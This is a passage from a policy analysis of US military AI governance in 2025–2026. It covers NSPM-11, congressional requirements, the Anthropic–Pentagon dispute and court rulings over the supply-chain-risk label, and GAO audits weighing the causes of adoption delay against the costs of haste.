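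EPIC was right about the memorandum as Trump signed it, but the governance policy he ordered at the same time could restore some of those protections. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, is more favourable and counts the memorandum's ban on unlawful surveillance among several signs that the administration has become more careful. However, the ban adds little on its own because such surveillance was already illegal.

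EPIC also noticed that Trump's wording on privacy refers to "American citizens", while many constitutional and legal protections cover noncitizens in the United States too. A memorandum can't take those protections away, but it can affect what officials check for, which is probably the more realistic worry.

Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger now at the Center for a New American Security, told the interviewer Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that incentives for speed would eventually push people "out of the loop". He argues that each side in a war has a reason to remove the slowest part of its decision-making, which is often a person. He expects this change to take decades, so he isn't predicting that Hegseth's orders will cause it.

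Annett and Giordano (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* that even when a person approves every strike, AI may already have narrowed the commander's options by filtering information and ranking choices. They write from the Pentagon's National Defense University, though in a personal capacity. They accept that AI can make operations faster and more effective, but they want military doctrine to specify where it may inform or speed up a decision and to keep responsibility with commanders. They also want officers to learn to recognize when a recommendation conflicts with the rules of engagement.

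Trump argues in NSPM-11 that AI can "enable precise operations that minimize harm to civilians". By that reasoning, delay can also harm civilians. Horowitz, in his half of the article with Nguyen, finds more continuity with Biden's policy than change, and says that experts from both parties have long wanted commanders to be accountable in the way the memorandum requires. But he doubts that people will trust this White House to carry out the memorandum.

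None of these critics says how much delay a limit would be worth, so they are as vague as Hegseth about how to weigh speed against limits. Their case is strongest where the person harmed may never find out, as with secret surveillance.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has acted on both arguments. In the defence act for fiscal year 2026, it mostly addressed the capacity to test. It provided for the assessment framework, the notices of waivers under Directive 3000.09, a testing "sandbox", a cross-functional team to evaluate AI and a subcommittee to decide who is accountable for overseeing AI. It also told the department to set up an AI institute at a university. The act also includes provisions for speed, such as continuous security authorization and acceptance of other services' approvals.

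According to Kane and Chaudhry, by August 2026 the department had missed the deadlines for the sandbox, the team and the subcommittee and had set up none of the three. If so, it fell behind on the part of the act meant to make fast adoption safe.

The bills for fiscal year 2027, which include provisions on human judgment and mission planning, deal more with limits on force. Nguyen wants Congress to go further by writing into law the revised directive, NSPM-11's assurance rules and its ban on unlawful domestic surveillance, and by funding independent evaluation. The missed deadlines suggest Congress would also have to check whether the department was complying.

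### Anthropic and the "any lawful use" clause

Defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the CDAO gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil. The department wanted Anthropic to drop all its usage restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept two, the bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the negotiations in detail.

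Anthropic had a different reason for each limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the department that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how grave a mistake could be. Better models and more testing could in principle remove that objection. He also argued that AI makes forms of surveillance possible that existing law "was not written to address". A more reliable model would not help with that problem and might make it worse.

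Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he noted was illegal, or in autonomous weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. The department objected to a supplier setting the rules on such uses, and Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military".

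Students at a Harvard debate made the same point more calmly in the Belfer Center's *Debating the U.S. National AI Strategy*, arguing that the maker of a rifle or an artillery piece gets no say in how the army uses it. The comparison is partly fair, but a rifle's maker does not usually warn that the rifle is unfit for the purpose. Parnell's assurance also went further than department policy, which permits autonomous weapons that pass its reviews. If Amodei was right about gaps in the law, a promise to follow the law would not have addressed the concern about surveillance.

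The department's fear of a veto had some basis. Under Secretary Emil Michael, who led the talks, said that Anthropic had suggested in December 2025 that officials call the company in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. No commander would want to depend on that during an operation. But the limits existed only in the contract, and Anthropic could not enforce them through the software or see how the department was using Claude.

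On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused on 26 February, saying Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products, giving some six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with Anthropic, even on unrelated work.

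Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March, relying on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned that the department would be running "a black box controlled by a hostile party". The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws.

| | California case | Washington case |
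|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | Section 3252 of Title 10, on risks to national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit |
| Early ruling | Judge blocked the measures in late March | Judges declined to suspend the designation on 8 April |
| Main ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
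| Latest known position | Designation and contractor ban set aside | Designation in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

In California, Judge Lin found that Trump and Hegseth had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had denied it a fair process. Section 3252 concerns the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system, and she held that Anthropic did not fit the definition. Michael had said that the company might shut Claude off in the middle of an operation. After Anthropic showed that it has no access to models once the department deploys them, the government instead cited the risk of a "poisoned" update. Department rules also required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, who was negotiating with Anthropic at the time.

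In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objected that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a supplier creates when it "reserves control over lawful military uses". Under Lin's ruling, the department could deal with this uncertainty by choosing another supplier, but it could not punish Anthropic across the whole economy.

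The D.C. Circuit gave the department more latitude. In April the judges refused to suspend the designation, weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of managing military purchases "during an active military conflict". In September Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, wrote that the department had "ample support" for finding a national-security risk, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports. He also found that Hegseth "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the 2018 act or the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. The two main rulings concern different statutes, so one designation could be upheld and the other rejected, but the two courts disagree on the Constitution.

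Some of the reasoning in Washington also supports testing. At the hearing in May, Katsas worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", and Rao called it a "fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. In California the government conceded that Claude is no riskier in this respect than any other AI model. If unpredictability justifies excluding one company's model, it is also a reason to test the other suppliers' models carefully before troops rely on them.

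On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse thinks the full court will probably rehear it because the court has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). In California, the government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

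For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and out of contractors' work on them, but Anthropic can still sell to civilian agencies and to contractors for their other business. NSPM-11 bars suppliers from disabling military systems, which Anthropic had no power to do through its deployed models, and does not settle who decides which uses are acceptable. Even if Anthropic wins both cases, it may never get its two limits back into a Pentagon contract, because the department could still buy from companies that don't ask for them.

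## What the evidence shows about delay and haste

Hegseth and his critics disagree about facts as well as priorities. Auditors have examined the causes of delay in some detail. The evidence on whether the new orders sped up adoption comes mostly from officials' own usage figures, and there is even less evidence on the harm caused by haste.

### Whether responsible-AI work slowed adoption

The most direct evidence comes from the GAO study of October 2026, for which auditors surveyed ten parts of the department about one AI project each. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists the ten as the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included tools to identify targets, process surveillance and improve tactical decisions, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't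 always followed, report shows* (2026).

The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The answers therefore describe the programme roughly as Hegseth inherited it, before his January 2026 strategy. The auditors warned that ten cases cannot show how common any result is across the department.

| What officials reported | Cases out of ten |
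|---|---|
| Their component had set up an oversight body in its guidance, or had begun to | 9 |
| Their component had taken steps to set up oversight activities | 7 |
| The system's outputs would get continuous monitoring after deployment | 7 |
| They did not know whether the outputs would get such monitoring | 3 |
| Their office had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| None of the project's requirements matched the responsible-AI tenets | 4 |

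The last row is the most relevant to the charge of delay. Four projects were under way even though none of their requirements matched the six tenets that Hicks set out in 2021. Some of the ten projects were at an early stage, so matching requirements might have come later. But Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, told NPR that the tenets came in a memo and that "it's not a department instruction". If projects can proceed without including the tenets, the tenets probably didn't delay many of them.

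The central office was also too small to delay much. A 2023 memo authorized ten responsible-AI posts under the CDAO, including one for an ethicist. By February 2026 the office had filled three, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest while the office was restructuring. In April 2026, almost four years after the department issued the Pathway, 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort were still incomplete, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

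The Responsible AI Working Council, where the services and agencies are supposed to sort out shared problems, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed other work, including a toolkit for generative AI. In his January 2026 speech Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years", but this committee had gone more than half a year without meeting. The lapse began in the last months of the Biden administration, before Hegseth took office.

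An office this small is unlikely to be the main cause of delay in a department of three million people. Projects generally did not have to wait for its signature, because the services carried out its guidance themselves. Its weakness may even have slowed some projects. Officials from four components said they ran into problems during the council's lapse that "would have benefited from collaboration", according to Bot Mutiny. The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating its work on the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to find out what other components were doing while it built its own oversight structure. A Marine Corps official said the responsible-AI tools weren't available on classified systems.

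This evidence does not rule out that responsible-AI work slowed adoption. The auditors studied how the department carried out and oversaw its guidance, and they did not measure delay. Nine of the ten components had created oversight bodies or begun to, and a board inside one of the services could add weeks to a project without the Pentagon's central staff knowing. Nobody appears to have published a figure for how much time an ethics or responsible-AI review adds, and Hegseth's strategy does not give one. The evidence that these reviews did little to slow adoption is indirect, but there is even less evidence that they were a serious obstacle.

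### What else slows military AI

Auditors have documented other causes of delay better. For GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), published in April, they reviewed 13 purchases at four federal agencies, including four at the Pentagon. They also interviewed officials at a fifth agency, the Commerce Department. Officials at all five described the same six difficulties:

- too few technical experts, such as data scientists and software engineers;
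- uncertainty over rights to data and intellectual property;
- contracting methods that are too slow for AI;
- trouble defining requirements and contract terms;
- uncertainty about how to test AI, both before and after buying it;
- prices that are hard to predict.

The auditors' list of difficulties does not include ethics review. This is limited evidence that ethics review posed no difficulty at the Pentagon, because the auditors kept only the difficulties that most of the five agencies had raised. They would have left out a complaint that only Pentagon officials made.

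The military examples are mostly about money and contracts. Officials from Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure for the Army, said the usual approach of developing a system for five years and then maintaining it does not suit AI. The Army rejected a proposal to license targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at about $300,000 per vehicle per year, or more than $500 million annually in total. Maven officials at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency held a two-day meeting on data rights and still wanted more training. The most striking delay officials reported, up to two years to award a contract, was at the Department of Veterans Affairs. Such a delay may not apply to the Pentagon, which can often use faster agreements outside the normal procurement rules.

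The department has also been slow to identify its AI staff. GAO had recommended that the CDAO set a timeline for defining and identifying the AI workforce. In 2024 the department planned to label the relevant jobs by September 2026 but said it needed more money. A year later it had given GAO no further information.

In some cases the problem was too little policy. According to the Defense Department's inspector general, the CDAO was late in writing AI policy, which caused confusion between that office and the chief information officer's.

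Much of this supports Hegseth, whose list of blockers included contracting, hiring and data sharing, but it supports him less on testing. Weapons programmes often blame their delays on problems found in tests, but GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) calls testing "the canary in the coal mine". Tests expose the unrealistic assumptions about cost, schedule and performance that programmes start with. Skipping them would speed up delivery but leave any faults in the weapon.

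The auditors found that the department's testing practices can waste time. Its policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending did not fully require programmes to involve testers early, test in repeated cycles or keep asking users for their views. Air Force Test Center officials said that testers had historically withheld their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers learned about faults late. These findings cover weapons in general, and the policies for software were closer to good practice. The findings still suggest that the department could save time by testing earlier and more often.

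Hegseth's acquisition order of November 2025 called for modern test infrastructure and less oversight of testing. The auditors' findings fit the call for better infrastructure more than the call for less oversight, but the auditors finished their draft before he issued the order and did not assess it.

An earlier attempt to speed up weapons programmes did not bring down the average expected delivery time. The department rewrote its acquisition policy in 2020 to emphasize speed. The expected time to deliver a first capability averaged 10 years across 82 major programmes in 2019 and about 12 years across 79 by June 2025. The two groups contain different programmes, so the policy may not have made anything slower.

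There is less evidence on authorizations to operate, which Hegseth also listed as a blocker. The nearest case is ChatGPT. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reports that the department approved it for unclassified work in August 2026 after "months of security testing". The testing took far longer than the 30 days in which Hegseth wants new models to arrive, but it was a security check rather than an ethics review. Whether the delay was worthwhile depends on what the testers found.

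### Whether the orders made adoption faster

GenAI.mil, which the department launched in December 2025, is the strongest evidence for Hegseth's case. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said on 22 September 2026 that roughly 80,000 people in the department had been using generative AI when Trump returned to office, relying on what he called "homebrew" models. By September, 1.7 million of the department's three million personnel had used GenAI.mil, and about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'*).

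Even if those numbers are rough, the increase is very large. The January 2026 strategy did not cause the launch, which came a month earlier, though Hegseth was already in charge. Chatbots were also spreading through civilian workplaces, so demand would have grown under any defense secretary. But staff needed the department to buy commercial models and put them on its networks, which it did under Hegseth.

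The usage figures conflict. *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) gave nearly the same total in early July as Mazol gave in September. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure from another senior official in the same week as Mazol's remarks. The number of users in one week cannot exceed the number who have ever used the platform, so Mazol may have repeated a figure from the summer, or the two officials may have counted users differently. If the July and September totals are both right, growth had almost stopped.

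Grok and ChatGPT also joined Google's Gemini on the platform on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). The figure of three million in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) includes everyone who is allowed to use these tools. By Mazol's figures, more than a million of them had never used them.

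Usage is also a poor guide to military value. A senior official said earlier in 2026 that staff had built 100,000 AI agents on GenAI.mil, but that number does not show how many of them do anything useful. Cameron Stanley, the current CDAO, seems more worried about the supply of computing power than about demand for AI. He said that AI "is getting put into everything", which scared him, and that the department lacked the computing capacity for it. He wants staff to choose models of the right size for the job. Neither a waiver from the Barrier Removal Board nor a new contract clause would fix a shortage of computing power by itself.

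Officials who work with military AI report mixed results. Paul Damchik, a senior technical adviser in Army intelligence, said that automated target recognition had "really earned its place" and had taken a huge burden off analysts. He also said that automated intelligence analysis "doesn't exist today", although people keep promising it. Keith Hardiman, the Air Force's deputy chief information officer, valued AI mostly for freeing people from low-value work and for helping with personnel and logistics. Both spoke at an industry event described in *Where AI is — and isn't — accelerating military missions today* (Mitchell, 2026), and neither gave measurements. Maven's object recognition work predates the orders of 2025 and 2026, so those orders can account for only part of the success Damchik described in target recognition.

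Kane and Chaudhry reported that the number of companies supplying frontier models on the most highly classified networks had risen from one to eight. That was fast, and the dispute with Anthropic had shown the danger of relying on one supplier. But clearing a company is only a first step, and in September Mazol was still describing the spread of frontier models to secret and top-secret networks as something the department was "going to" do. The department also planned to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), so some of the new capacity replaced a supplier that Hegseth had excluded.

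GenAI.mil, an office tool with half a million regular users, has the easiest results to count of the seven pace-setting projects. It is unclear whether the other six gave their first demonstrations by the 9 July deadline. Swarm Forge and Agent Network would be a better test of Hegseth's method because they are meant to change how units fight, which the number of GenAI.mil users doesn't measure.

### What haste has cost

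In Operation Epic Fury, a major US campaign against Iran in 2026, Central Command used Claude through the Maven Smart System, a platform made by the data company Palantir, according to Kane and Chaudhry. The military has confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, Fox News reported. A Pentagon official said in September that more than 100,000 personnel use Maven, according to Harper.

AI's involvement in a strike does not show that it caused any particular mistake. To blame it for a wrongful strike, an inquiry would have to establish what the software recommended, what data it used, what the people who approved the strike checked and how long they had. The mistake might have come from old intelligence that a human analyst would have trusted just as readily. An inquiry that confirmed civilian deaths without examining these points would not establish whether AI was at fault. Testing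 Trump's argument that AI makes strikes more precise would likewise require a comparison with similar strikes planned without it.

The campaign is also a poor test of Hegseth's orders, because both Maven and Claude reached the military under the older rules. How well or badly the tools worked in Iran could therefore reflect those rules as well as the January 2026 strategy.

The best-documented harm from haste is an older and less dramatic problem with Maven's contracts. Maven officials told GAO that the department first funded the project without well-defined requirements because it wanted new capabilities as quickly as possible. They then found that they could not hold suppliers to the weekly deliverables they needed. For years, they also had little contractual power to make suppliers fix a model that performed badly. By the time of the audit, at least seven years after the project began,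 they were adding performance requirements for the models before awarding the next contracts. Hegseth could fairly reply that the early start was worth it, since Maven is now one of the department's most widely used AI systems.

A civilian case shows how a rushed purchase can leave a buyer unable to require tests. The Federal Emergency Management Agency wanted software to help communities plan for disasters and could not meet its deadlines through a new contract. It used an existing contract instead, then found that the terms did not let it require the supplier to test the software after the award. A military office in a similar hurry could easily end up in the same position.

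For other harms, the evidence so far consists only of warnings. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff at the operational test office, which Hegseth cut in 2025, said the cuts make it more likely that troops will receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. The staff did not point to a weapon that had failed.

Failures may also be hard to see. Three of the ten officials in the October survey did not know whether their systems would get continuous monitoring once in use. A military that does not monitor its AI in use will record few of its errors, so a short list of known failures is weak evidence that haste has been safe. The auditors recommended a charter for the Responsible AI Working Council and action on the staff shortage. The department agreed to both, but had done neither by 22 October, according to NPR.
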